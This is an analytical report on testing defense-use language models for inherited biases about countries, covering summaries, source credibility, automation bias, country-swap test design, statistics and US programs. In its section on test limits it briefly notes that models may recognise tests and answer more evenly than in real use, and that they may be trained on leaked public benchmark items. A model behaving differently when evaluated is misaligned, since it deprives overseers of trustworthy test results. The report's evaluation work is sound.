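Suppose the original model's estimates for two countries differ by 0.85 in log-odds on identical evidence, and the adapted model's differ by 0.80. Fine-tuning has then preserved 94% of the gap. This ratio is unstable when the original gap is close to zero, and any new gap after fine-tuning would then matter more. Anyone with EdgeRunner's weights could make the comparison, because the weights of the original model, gpt-oss-20b, are public. EdgeRunner's developers intend it for offline devices, which often have little memory, so any quantized copy a unit runs needs the same test.

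## What happens when analysts use the models for threat assessments and summaries

A model's prior about a country affects a decision only if it shapes the text that someone reads. It could influence which reports the model selects, which details it leaves out of a summary, whose account it presents as fact, what motive it infers, or how confidently it words its conclusions. An analyst could also notice the slant and remove it. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly outside intelligence work.

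### One collision, two accurate summaries

Suppose a coast guard cutter from Arland collides with a trawler from Besmar, in waters that both of these invented countries claim. A model has six items to summarize:

- Arland's foreign ministry says that the trawler turned across the cutter's bow.
- Besmar's foreign ministry says that the cutter rammed the trawler.
- Tracking data show that the trawler turned 90 seconds before the impact and that the cutter did not slow down.
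- In a radio recording, the cutter twice orders the trawler to stop, and the trawler replies that its steering has failed.
- A harbor log records a repair to the trawler's steering two weeks earlier.
- A satellite image shows two more Arland cutters leaving port that morning.

A model with a prior against Besmar might produce this:

> A Besmar trawler turned across the bow of an Arland coast guard cutter that had twice ordered it to stop. Besmar claims that the cutter rammed the trawler. The turn was probably a deliberate test of Arland's patrols.

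A model with a prior against Arland might produce this instead:

> An Arland coast guard cutter struck a Besmar trawler that had reported a steering failure. Arland claims that the trawler turned into the cutter's path. The cutter did not slow down, and two more cutters had left port that morning, so Arland was probably enforcing its claim by force.

Every factual statement in both summaries has a source, but each summary leaves out most of the evidence for the other side and uses the word "claims" for only one government's statements. Neither mentions that the collision may have been an accident.

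The same choice of words comes up in real disputes. For the Greek Civil War, Salnikov and colleagues' test set includes an American text that describes US aid as "crucial support" and a Soviet text that describes it as "undue intervention".

Omissions are the hardest of these effects for a reader to correct. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the trawler turned deliberately. If the radio reply and the harbor log are together three times as likely after a real steering failure as after a deliberate turn, the estimate should drop to 25%, which is "unlikely" on Directive 203's scale. An analyst who reads only the first summary has no reason to lower the estimate, and may raise it because of the word "probably".

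### Source names and credibility

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) examines how a source's name affects which reports a model selects. The study tested twelve models from six developers. In one experiment, the models had to choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 news events. The three articles came from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet.

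Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets more when they could see the outlets' names. When the team swapped the names, the selections changed, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favor any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

Prompts with a concrete criterion worked better. In a shopping task, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritize price raised the share of cases in which it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. A defense office might therefore reduce bias more by requiring the model to include each government's account and all the physical evidence than by asking it to be neutral.

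The models' direct ratings of outlets often didn't match their selections, so asking a model which sources it prefers is a poor way to predict which it will select. The label used for an outlet also affected selections. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle. An office that monitors social media could get different results depending on how its software labels each post.

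Larger models tended to rank sources similarly, so a second vendor's model is a weak check on the first. However, two models built from the same Llama base had markedly different preferences after different post-training. The news experiment compared political leanings rather than countries.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) varied the nationality of the supposed author. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, under ten descriptions of the source. When no source was given, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.4% for DeepSeek, 14.2% for Grok 2 and 2.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5% was not statistically significant.

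Part of this drop may reflect the model's assumptions about what Chinese people believe rather than distrust of them. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese person. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Intelligence analysts often give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's expected position, so a model that scores such statements lower may discard some of the most informative reports. The pattern was different for the war in Gaza, where DeepSeek and Mistral gave slightly higher agreement scores to statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly lower scores to those attributed to Americans.

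A model's label for a source's slant isn't a dependable correction either. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) compared how several models classified the same coverage of the Israel-Hamas war. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, classified 12% of the BBC's wartime coverage as left-leaning and 46% as right-leaning, while DeepSeek classified 49% of it as left-leaning.

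### When documents contradict what the model learned

Retrieval lets the model work from the agency's documents, but this may not solve the problem. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested whether supplied text overrides what a model learned in training. They identified facts on which each model gave consistent answers, then supplied passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible alternative was the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party.

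The effect of contradicting a model's training depended on the task. It made little difference when the models only had to copy out a sentence. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with ones that matched its training. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with matching passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and only 33.7% with plausible contradictions. The same model relied too much on its training in one task and too much on the passage in another.

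Summarizing falls between copying a sentence and answering from a passage, because the model has to select and rephrase. A country prior could affect the summary by making some reports less plausible to the model than others. The model might discount a true report that a normally peaceful state is preparing an attack, but accept a planted report that fits its expectations. Intelligence reports are less absurd than a dance party on Phobos, so the effect on them may be much smaller than 31 points.

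*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses "compliance" to mean that a model follows retrieved text that conflicts with what it learned in training. Standard retrieval systems can do this because they generate answers directly from the retrieved text, without a separate step to detect and resolve conflicts. According to the literature review in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), whether a model follows the supplied text also depends on how prominent the subject was in the pretraining data and how firmly the text is worded. If hedged text has less influence, a model could be less likely to follow a carefully qualified intelligence report about a much-discussed adversary.

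Sun and colleagues found that models relied more on a document when the prompt repeated it or asked for reasons. This would help with plain summaries, but it would hurt when the model needs background knowledge to recognize a false report. They also found that when models were used as graders, their background knowledge influenced their verdicts, so an automated reviewer might approve a slanted summary that matches its prior.

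The analyst's request can also slant the answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on data analysis. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it when pushed toward a particular answer. If an analyst asks for evidence that Besmar staged the collision, the model with the better benchmark scores could therefore give the more one-sided answer.

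### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

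Participants changed their initial answer 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Some of these changes were corrections, so the rates measure reliance on advice rather than error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the earlier participants. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the earlier participants.

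The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may be misleading. The analysis was meant to cover only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But it includes 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 expected before that filter (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions). Many of the "rejections" may therefore be cases in which the advice confirmed the first answer and the cadet kept it.

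The cadets' lower error rate supports the view that trained people are harder to mislead, but doesn't show that training was the cause. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. Cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the groups may have differed in other ways, and the public answered three years earlier.

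Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests covered the task at hand, but a department-approved model may have passed its security tests without anyone checking its assumptions about countries.

A slanted summary is harder to catch than a misidentified aircraft. Participants in the easy rounds could check the wing and tail against a guide, but nothing in the collision summary shows that a radio reply is missing. Kahn and colleagues note that their design couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system didn't alert them. They also cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied, so analysts may check less as the models improve. Time pressure could make this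 worse. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

### Experts and models in the same wargame

Reliance on a model would matter less if its judgments were close to an expert's. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 48 teams made up of 214 people with national security backgrounds played a wargame of a US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing and simulated similar teams, with 80 games for each set-up.

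The players could choose from 21 actions. For 16 of them, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the humans in how often it chose the action. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison may have missed some real differences. Humans and models both changed their responses depending on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo, so the models did respond to the evidence. But the simulated players agreed with one another to an unrealistic degree, and describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

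These results are dated, because far more capable models have replaced all three. They also can't be used to identify a country prior, because the United States was always the side making the decisions and China was always the opponent. A hawkish choice could therefore reflect an assumption about China or a general approach to naval crises.

### Whether trained analysts and reviewers would catch a slant

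A defender of the tools could reply that a model's draft is only a starting point. Analysts have training, finished products cite their sources, and reviewers check them. ODNI's Directive 203 supports this reply. It requires annual training, a regular program of product evaluation in every agency, and an official in each who handles analysts' complaints about bias. The standards date from 2007, and ODNI most recently reapproved them in June 2023, according to the intelligence agencies' page *IC Analytic Standards*. They address each way a prior could enter a product:

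| Where the prior enters | What Directive 203 requires | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reports | Use all relevant information and identify critical gaps | Reports that the software ranked too low for the analyst to see |
| Dropped details | Acknowledge significant contrary information | A missing detail, if the reviewer opens only the sources that the draft cites |
| Credibility | Describe each source's access, motivation and possible bias | The word "claims" for only one of two interested governments |
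| Motive | State key assumptions and assess plausible alternatives | A weak alternative that the same model suggested |
| Confidence | Use standard likelihood terms and explain the uncertainty | A casual "probably" that the analyst copies from the draft |

Both collision summaries would pass a citation check but fail the requirement to assess alternatives, since neither considers an accident. Directive 203 also requires indicators that would change the judgment, and a reviewer looking for one would soon consider the trawler's steering. Someone who applies these standards with the original reports at hand can therefore catch this slant.

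Whether people do so consistently is less certain, because a contributor to The Cipher Brief reports that, in their experience, few assessments followed the directive's probability scale. The standards also apply to finished analytic products. A machine summary that an analyst reads while preparing one may not count as a finished product, so it might go unreviewed.

Review works partly because different people make different mistakes. Directive 203 requires agencies to draw attention to significant disagreements between them, which warns the reader that a judgment is uncertain. If two agencies start from summaries by the same model, they may share its slant and have no disagreement to report.

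The human studies suggest that training reduces the problem without eliminating it. Even the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, on a task where they could see the correct answer. None of these studies tested how many working analysts would notice a slanted summary when they also had the full set of reports.

### Field reports and the BENGAL program

No public study appears to have measured country priors in a defense tool that analysts actually use. Public evidence on how people use these tools is mostly anecdotal. In September 2026 Vincent quoted two anonymous officials with access to GenAI.mil. One had told staff not to bring in any product they hadn't run through AI "at least once", partly to make them learn the skill. The other warned against overselling the department's progress, and said work that takes 20 minutes with a commercial model at home would take four hours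 on government systems.

The first official's rule requires staff on one unnamed team to use the models whether or not they find them helpful. The article doesn't specify what the team produces. Using a model to check the grammar of a finished paper is much less risky than having the model write the first draft.

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, runs BENGAL, the research program closest to the question. Its draft description, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), put bias first among four topics. The program sought ways to detect ideological, cultural and other biases that might "suppress or promote relevant content" and so mislead a user. It also proposed using models to show analysts contrasting perspectives on the same event, which would be useful in the collision case.

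The program has since narrowed, at least on paper. IARPA's *BENGAL*, the current program page, describes a two-year effort that began in 2026 and lists three topics: hallucinations, sensitive information and poisoned sources. Bias in a model's output is no longer a separate topic, although the third topic includes extracting reliable information from biased sources. IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023), a fact sheet from December of that year, referred to "LLM biases, threats and vulnerabilities", and the current page omits "biases" from that phrase. The work itself may not have narrowed. After the research teams were selected, MeriTalk quoted IARPA's director, Rick Muller, as saying that the program was looking at how bias effects enter AI models.

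The page lists five research teams, at Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, with Los Alamos National Laboratory as a testing partner. It lists no results, but the 2023 draft called for software and performance reports from the fourth month onward, so the agency may already have some. The draft also excluded approaches that required classified data, so the program's results may not apply directly to tools on classified networks.

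The Defense Department has shown that it can run a large bias test. In a military medicine exercise reported by DefenseScoop, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models and recorded over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. The department withheld the models' names.

A similar exercise on countries could already have taken place in private. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, discusses a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security agencies. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes that the memorandum brings testing in-house.

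## How to test a defense model for inherited priors

To find out which priors about countries its own tool has inherited, a defense office would need four kinds of test: country-swap cases, the same cases on earlier versions of the model, forecasts that it later scores against events, and trials with working analysts. Published audits aren't enough because they cover public models and rarely compare the gaps they find between countries with the historical record. The country-swap cases come first because a computer can run them in days. The other tests take longer and are easier to plan once the office knows which countries to focus on.

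### Writing the country-swap cases

The office takes a situation from its own work, such as a brigade moving toward a border, and writes it so that either of two countries could be the one moving. It gives the model one version with country X and one with country Y, and each time asks for the probability of a specific event, such as an attack within 30 days. It asks for a probability because a recommendation would mix the model's beliefs with its preferences, a limitation that applies to the recommendations Jensen and colleagues asked for in the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark.

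Details other than the country can also change the answer, and the office can cancel them out as Bladon and Bent did. They wrote each type of scenario in two variants, one that names the aggressor first and one that names the defender first. If the aggressor always came first, a model that tends to favor the first country named would appear to favor aggressors. They also reversed the question. For a forecast, the office can do this by asking in a separate prompt for the probability that the brigade goes home without attacking. The two answers should add up to 100%. If both are 60%, the model is rating whichever outcome it is asked about as likely, and its country gap on that case means little.

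Testers should run the cases in English and in the other languages the desk uses, translating each case in full. Bladon and Bent found that translating only the question into Chinese moved Qwen's score a little over half as far as translating both the question and the scenario.

Two more versions of each case would help to separate a starting assumption from a misreading of evidence. The first adds a single report, such as the arrival of field hospitals. Suppose the estimate for X then rises from 30% to 46%, and the estimate for Y from 5% to 6%. The report has raised the log-odds by 0.69 for X but only 0.19 for Y. Different base rates can't explain that difference, but it might be explained by Y routinely taking field hospitals on exercises. The second version gives both countries the same record, such as three attacks in the last 20 similar movements. If the gap between the two estimates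 persists, the model is not fully using that record.

The office also needs to know how much the answers vary by chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and ran every prompt five times, with the answer options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. With one run per version, an office could easily mistake this noise for a difference between countries. It should average several runs and include dummy swaps in which the country stays the same.

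### Scoring the written assessment

Analysts rarely ask for just a number, so the model should also write a short assessment of each case in the office's usual format. Chupilkin's endorsement experiment showed that asking for reasons can create or remove a gap between countries. Two people who don't know which country each case named can read the assessments with the names masked and assign each one a term from Directive 203's probability scale. The office then compares those terms with the model's numbers. If the model gives both countries 40% but readers take one assessment to mean "unlikely" and the other "likely", the bias is in the wording.

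Masking the country's name is imperfect, because a reference to a particular strait or missile can still identify it. Using a second AI model as the reader costs less than using people, but it is risky because Sun and colleagues found that a grader's background knowledge influences its verdicts. People should at least check a sample of the model's verdicts.

Follow-up questions are worth adding. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* describes how three faculty panels orally examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in early 2026. All four passed, but the unscripted dialogue revealed differences in performance that general-purpose tests had missed. An examiner could ask the model what evidence would change its assessment, then supply that evidence and see whether the model changes its answer as readily for one country as for the other.

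### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose the model must choose between "attack" and "exercise" for each case. Only the pairs in which its answer changes with the country show which country it suspects more. If the model chooses "attack" only for X in 12.5% of pairs and only for Y in 7.5%, its answer changes in 20% of pairs, and the net shift is 5 percentage points against X.

McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, checks whether chance could produce so uneven a split. The number of pairs it needs is approximately:

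n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 620

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% risk of detecting a shift when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size. Of the 620 pairs, about 124 would change, 78 in one direction and 46 in the other.

| Net shift to detect | Share of pairs that change | Pairs for one comparison | Pairs for each of 28 comparisons |
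|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20% | 620 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 40% | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 10 points | 20% | 150 | 300 |
| 10 points | 40% | 310 | 610 |

A test that is too small can miss a model's bias. With 100 pairs, it would miss the 5-point shift in the example about four times in five. A buyer who asks only for "no significant difference" therefore rewards a vendor for running a small test. A safer requirement is that the whole confidence interval for the difference fall within a set tolerance, such as 5 points either way.

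The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If an office writes 62 cases, rewords each one ten times, and the results within a case have a correlation of 0.2, the 620 pairs are only as informative as about 220 independent ones. Jensen and colleagues handled this in the nuclear benchmark by treating each scenario, rather than each response, as the unit of analysis. The largest of the main public sets of country-swap cases has 400 separate scenarios, fewer than the 620 required. The 151 in the nuclear benchmark would be just enough to detect a 10-point shift between two countries.

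Asking the model for probabilities reduces the number of pairs needed. Near 50%, a shift of 5 percentage points equals about 0.2 in log-odds. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, which an office could check in a pilot, about 200 pairs are enough to detect that shift.

### What 28 comparisons do to false alarms

Eight countries make 28 pairs. If the model has no country priors at all and the office tests every pair at 5% significance, it should still expect 1.4 false alarms (28 × 0.05). The chance of at least one is 76% if the comparisons are independent:

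1 − 0.95²⁸ = 0.76

An office that then reports only its most striking pair will probably be reporting noise.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each comparison needs a p-value below about 0.18%. This doubles the required number of pairs, as the last column of the table shows. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which the nuclear benchmark used, is slightly less strict. It applies the 0.18% threshold to the strongest result, then 5% divided by 27 to the next, and so on until one fails. The benchmark also had 28 comparisons, between pairs of models. After correction, 27 were significant for escalation, 10 for arms control, 5 for non-proliferation and none for proliferation.

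The test can also take a lot of computing time. With two countries, two directions of the question, three languages and five runs, each pair requires 60 answers. Twenty-eight comparisons of 1,240 pairs each would require about 2.1 million answers, more than five times as many as the nuclear benchmark collected. Most offices don't need all 28 comparisons, and an office that specifies three in advance needs about 830 pairs for each.

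### Finding where a gap entered

When a gap appears, running the same cases on the base, commercial and defense versions of the model can show where it came from. The figures below are invented examples of the gap, measured as the difference in log-odds between two countries.

| Base | Commercial | Defense | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Pretraining |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | The vendor's post-training |
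| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Defense retraining, the system prompt or the retrieved documents |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Pretraining, with a correction that defense retraining undid |

The office can distinguish between the possibilities in the third row by running the defense version without its system prompt and documents. If the gap disappears, the prompt or documents caused it, not the weights, and an administrator may be able to fix the problem in an afternoon.

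Small differences between versions should be interpreted cautiously because the versions rarely receive identical prompts. The base model, for example, needs its questions written as text to continue. Bladon and Bent put a neutral sentence before the question for chat models but not for base models. Removing that sentence, or adding it to both, changed the difference between the versions by up to about 0.3 log-odds. A difference of 0.2 log-odds between a commercial and a defense version could therefore come from the prompt alone.

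The buyer can usually run only part of this comparison. With a closed model, the vendor has to test the base version or give the buyer access to it. A buyer who starts from an open model can often run every version itself.

### Scoring forecasts against what happened

To learn whether a gap between two countries is justified, the office needs forecasts about real countries and a record of what those countries later did.

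Suppose the model gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events involving country A, such as an incursion into a neighbor's airspace, and 18 of them happen. It gives a 5% chance to each of 100 similar events involving country B, and five happen. The gap between the model's forecasts, 30% and 5%, is 2.10 in log-odds. The gap between the observed rates, 18% and 5%, is 1.43. About two thirds of the model's gap therefore reflects a real difference in base rates, and the remaining 0.67 exaggerates the threat from A.

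Comparing Brier scores, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, between countries would mislead the office. The Brier score is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The model scores 0.162 on A and 0.048 on B. Most of this difference comes from the events' true rates rather than bias, because an event that happens 18% of the time is harder to predict than one that happens 5% of the time. Someone who knew A's true rate and forecast 18% every time would still score 0.148, so only 0.014 of A's score comes from the model's overestimate.

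Real forecasts vary from question to question, so the office would fit a line for each country:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the model's forecast)

A well-calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If b is close to 1 and a is negative for one country, the model consistently overestimates the threat from that country. The model's forecasts are too extreme if b is below 1 and not extreme enough if b is above 1.

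The main difficulty is finding enough events. Even with 100 forecasts for A, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 27%. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that estimating the probability of specified events can help governments manage escalation, but wars between nuclear-armed states are too rare for an office to score forecasts of them. It has to use smaller events, such as missile tests, unannounced exercises and expulsions of diplomats, and assume that any bias in those forecasts also applies to larger events. The events must also happen after the model's training ended, and the office must store each forecast before the outcome is known, because otherwise the model may be recalling the outcome instead of forecasting it.

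### Analysts with and without the tool

A prior in a model matters less if analysts correct for it, so any test that ends with the model's output reveals little about the decisions humans make with it. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that simulations in which models play nuclear crises against each other offer little insight into conflicts that humans control.

A trial can measure how much of a model's slant passes into analysts' judgment. Every analyst receives the same case and the same original reports. One group also reads a draft from the model that reached 46% in the field hospital example, and another reads a draft from the model that reached 67%. The estimates in the drafts differ by 0.85 in log-odds. If the two groups' own estimates differ by 0.34, 40% of the slant has passed into their judgment. A third group works without a draft, which shows whether the tool improves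 speed or accuracy enough to justify the risk.

Such a trial needs more analysts than many offices have. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, detecting a difference of 0.34 takes about 136 analysts in each group when each analyst judges one case. Giving each analyst several cases, some with a draft and some without, reduces the number considerably. Some of the drafts should leave out an important report, because Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment couldn't test for errors of omission.

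The office should also count how often analysts reject a correct draft, because an analyst who distrusts every draft would pass a test for automation bias but gain nothing from the tool. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Defense Department program on autonomous air combat in which test pilots often overrode the system too early because its tactics were unfamiliar.

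### What these tests can miss

A model's judgment of a government's intentions often can't be checked against later events. A government that moves a brigade, meets a strong response and brings it home may have planned an attack or never considered one. It is similarly hard to tell whether recommendations in the nuclear benchmark are biased. Averaged across its eight models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea, compared with 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and Pakistan threatens early use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of written answers, a quarter of those advising China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The team had no expert answers for comparison. With a panel of analysts from different agencies,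 an office could at least see whether the model's answers fall outside the range of informed opinion.

**Refusals.** A model may decline to assess one country but not another, so the office should report refusals by country instead of discarding them. It also has to check that apparent refusals aren't formatting problems. GLM's chat version began its answers with a line break, and a test that looked only for "A" or "B" at the start would have recorded almost no valid answers. Once Bladon and Bent supplied the line break, the model answered normally. Fixed options can also hide a preference. When the nuclear benchmark included "none of the above" on a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of answers on escalation and 39% on the other subjects, often to propose a combination of the listed options or to attach conditions.

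**Leaked items.** The scenarios from Bladon and Bent and from the nuclear benchmark are public. Other researchers can therefore check the work, but developers may also train future models on the same questions, deliberately or by accident. A buyer therefore needs a private set, with some new cases each year. If a model shows a much smaller gap on the public cases than on the private ones, it has probably been trained on the public ones. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. According to Executive Gov, the institute's AI center also began work in March 2026 with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. Such methods could let an agency test a vendor's model without either side disclosing confidential material.

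Current models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary work, and a tidy paragraph about two countries and a border looks like a test. A model that recognizes a test may answer more evenly than it does for an analyst. To check for this, the office can write the cases as normal cables, with report numbers and irrelevant detail, and compare the results with those from the plain versions. It should do this on a separate copy of the system, because a fabricated report of an attack could end up in someone's briefing if it were placed on a live network.

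**Implausible swaps.** Some scenarios are plausible only for certain countries. If a test replaces China with Switzerland in a naval blockade, the model should assign a lower probability, so the difference isn't evidence of an inherited prior. The nuclear benchmark limited each scenario to suitable states. For example, only nuclear-armed states could face a decision about nuclear escalation. This keeps the cases plausible but excludes many comparisons. A swap may be impossible for the crises that worry planners most, such as one over Taiwan, and the office then has to rely on forecasts and on changes to the evidence.

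A defense tool that carries out a chain of steps by itself would need a test that also runs over many steps, because a single question can't reveal a bias that develops over those steps. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) has models act as agents in a simulated conflict over several turns and measures regional bias, among other things.

**Updates.** Test results apply to one version of a model. When the Pentagon moved its classified work away from Anthropic in 2026, as Vincent reported, any results for Claude no longer applied to the model analysts were using. An update from the same vendor can also make results outdated, with less publicity. The Federation of American Scientists' memo notes that there is no consensus on how often to retest a deployed system. The department aims to field new models within 30 days of release, so an office could rerun the country-swap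 cases on every update but could not wait for forecasts to resolve. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the forecasts and analyst trials only when the country-swap results change.

### Reading the model's internal activity

An office could train an internal probe, of the kind Slocum and colleagues used, to distinguish the model's internal activity for hostile movements from its activity for harmless ones. The training cases would be about invented countries. The office would then apply the probe to cases about real countries, before the model writes its answer. This could reveal an assumption that the answer hides, for example because the model refuses, detects the test or writes in a carefully balanced style.

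Probes require access to the model's internal activity, which vendors of closed models seldom give. If all the hostile training cases use alarming language, a probe may detect the language instead of the expectation. Researchers can check for this by altering the internal activity that the probe responds to and seeing whether the model's forecast changes.

The evidence on the reliability of probes is mixed. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe caught most of the implanted claims but missed the most plausible ones. An unfounded assumption about a country is likely to be plausible too, because an analyst would notice an implausible one. No public study appears to have validated a probe for country priors. In 2026, an office can use a probe to decide which countries to test more thoroughly, but shouldn't approve or reject a model based on the probe's results.

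### MYSTIC DEPOT and the Defense Benchmarking Suite

US agencies spent early 2026 looking for better ways to test AI. In January, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked companies for methods and best practices.

In March, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in a larger program called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* describes its two parts. The harness is software that connects to any vendor's model, runs the tests, scores the answers and keeps monitoring the model afterward. The benchmarks are the tests, which cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. Companies had until March 24 to respond.

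Several of the DOW and ODNI requirements for AI evaluation would suit a test for country priors. *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the benchmarks must resist gaming and use open models to set fair baselines. Experts must also be able to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. According to Peck, the announcement says evaluation must show whether the combination achieves better mission outcomes than either alone.

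Press accounts of the solicitation do not mention country bias, however. The solicitation calls for fairness between vendors and types of model. A harness that can run any benchmark could run country-swap cases, but someone would have to write them and an agency would have to ask for them. No public notice of an award appears to exist, so it is unclear whether anyone is building the harness.

On December 19, 2025, CSIS proposed a Defense Benchmarking Suite, a shared repository of military tests that universities, nonprofits, companies and government would build. In CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Jensen and Atalan count 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Only about 2% concern defense, and most of those are about cyberattacks or biosecurity. Jensen and Atalan want "uplift studies", which compare the same task with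 and without AI, and tests of whether a model changes its confidence in an intelligence assessment when new information arrives. They also want benchmarks to reveal biases that could skew human decisions, though their example is excessive aggression rather than unequal treatment of countries.

The clearest result since then is the nuclear benchmark, which the same CSIS lab built with Scale AI and announced on December 3, 2026. The lab and Scale AI don't present it as part of the suite, and it doesn't include trials with people. But it puts real countries into identical scenarios and tests newer models than the earlier CSIS benchmark did, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) acknowledges that the benchmark can't determine whether differences in the results come from bias or from legitimate differences between the scenarios. Scale AI also adapts models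 for national security users, so a buyer choosing between vendors would want someone else to run the test.

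## What US law, policy and contracts require

No published US law or policy appears to require a defense office to check whether its model starts from different assumptions about different countries. Several would let an office run such a check or ask a vendor for related information, but most of these were written to address a different problem, usually political slant that a company builds in on purpose. Directive 203 requires analysts to state their assumptions, but it governs the finished analysis, not the software used to produce it.

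### Intended and unintended bias

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply both principles in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), dated December 11, 2025.

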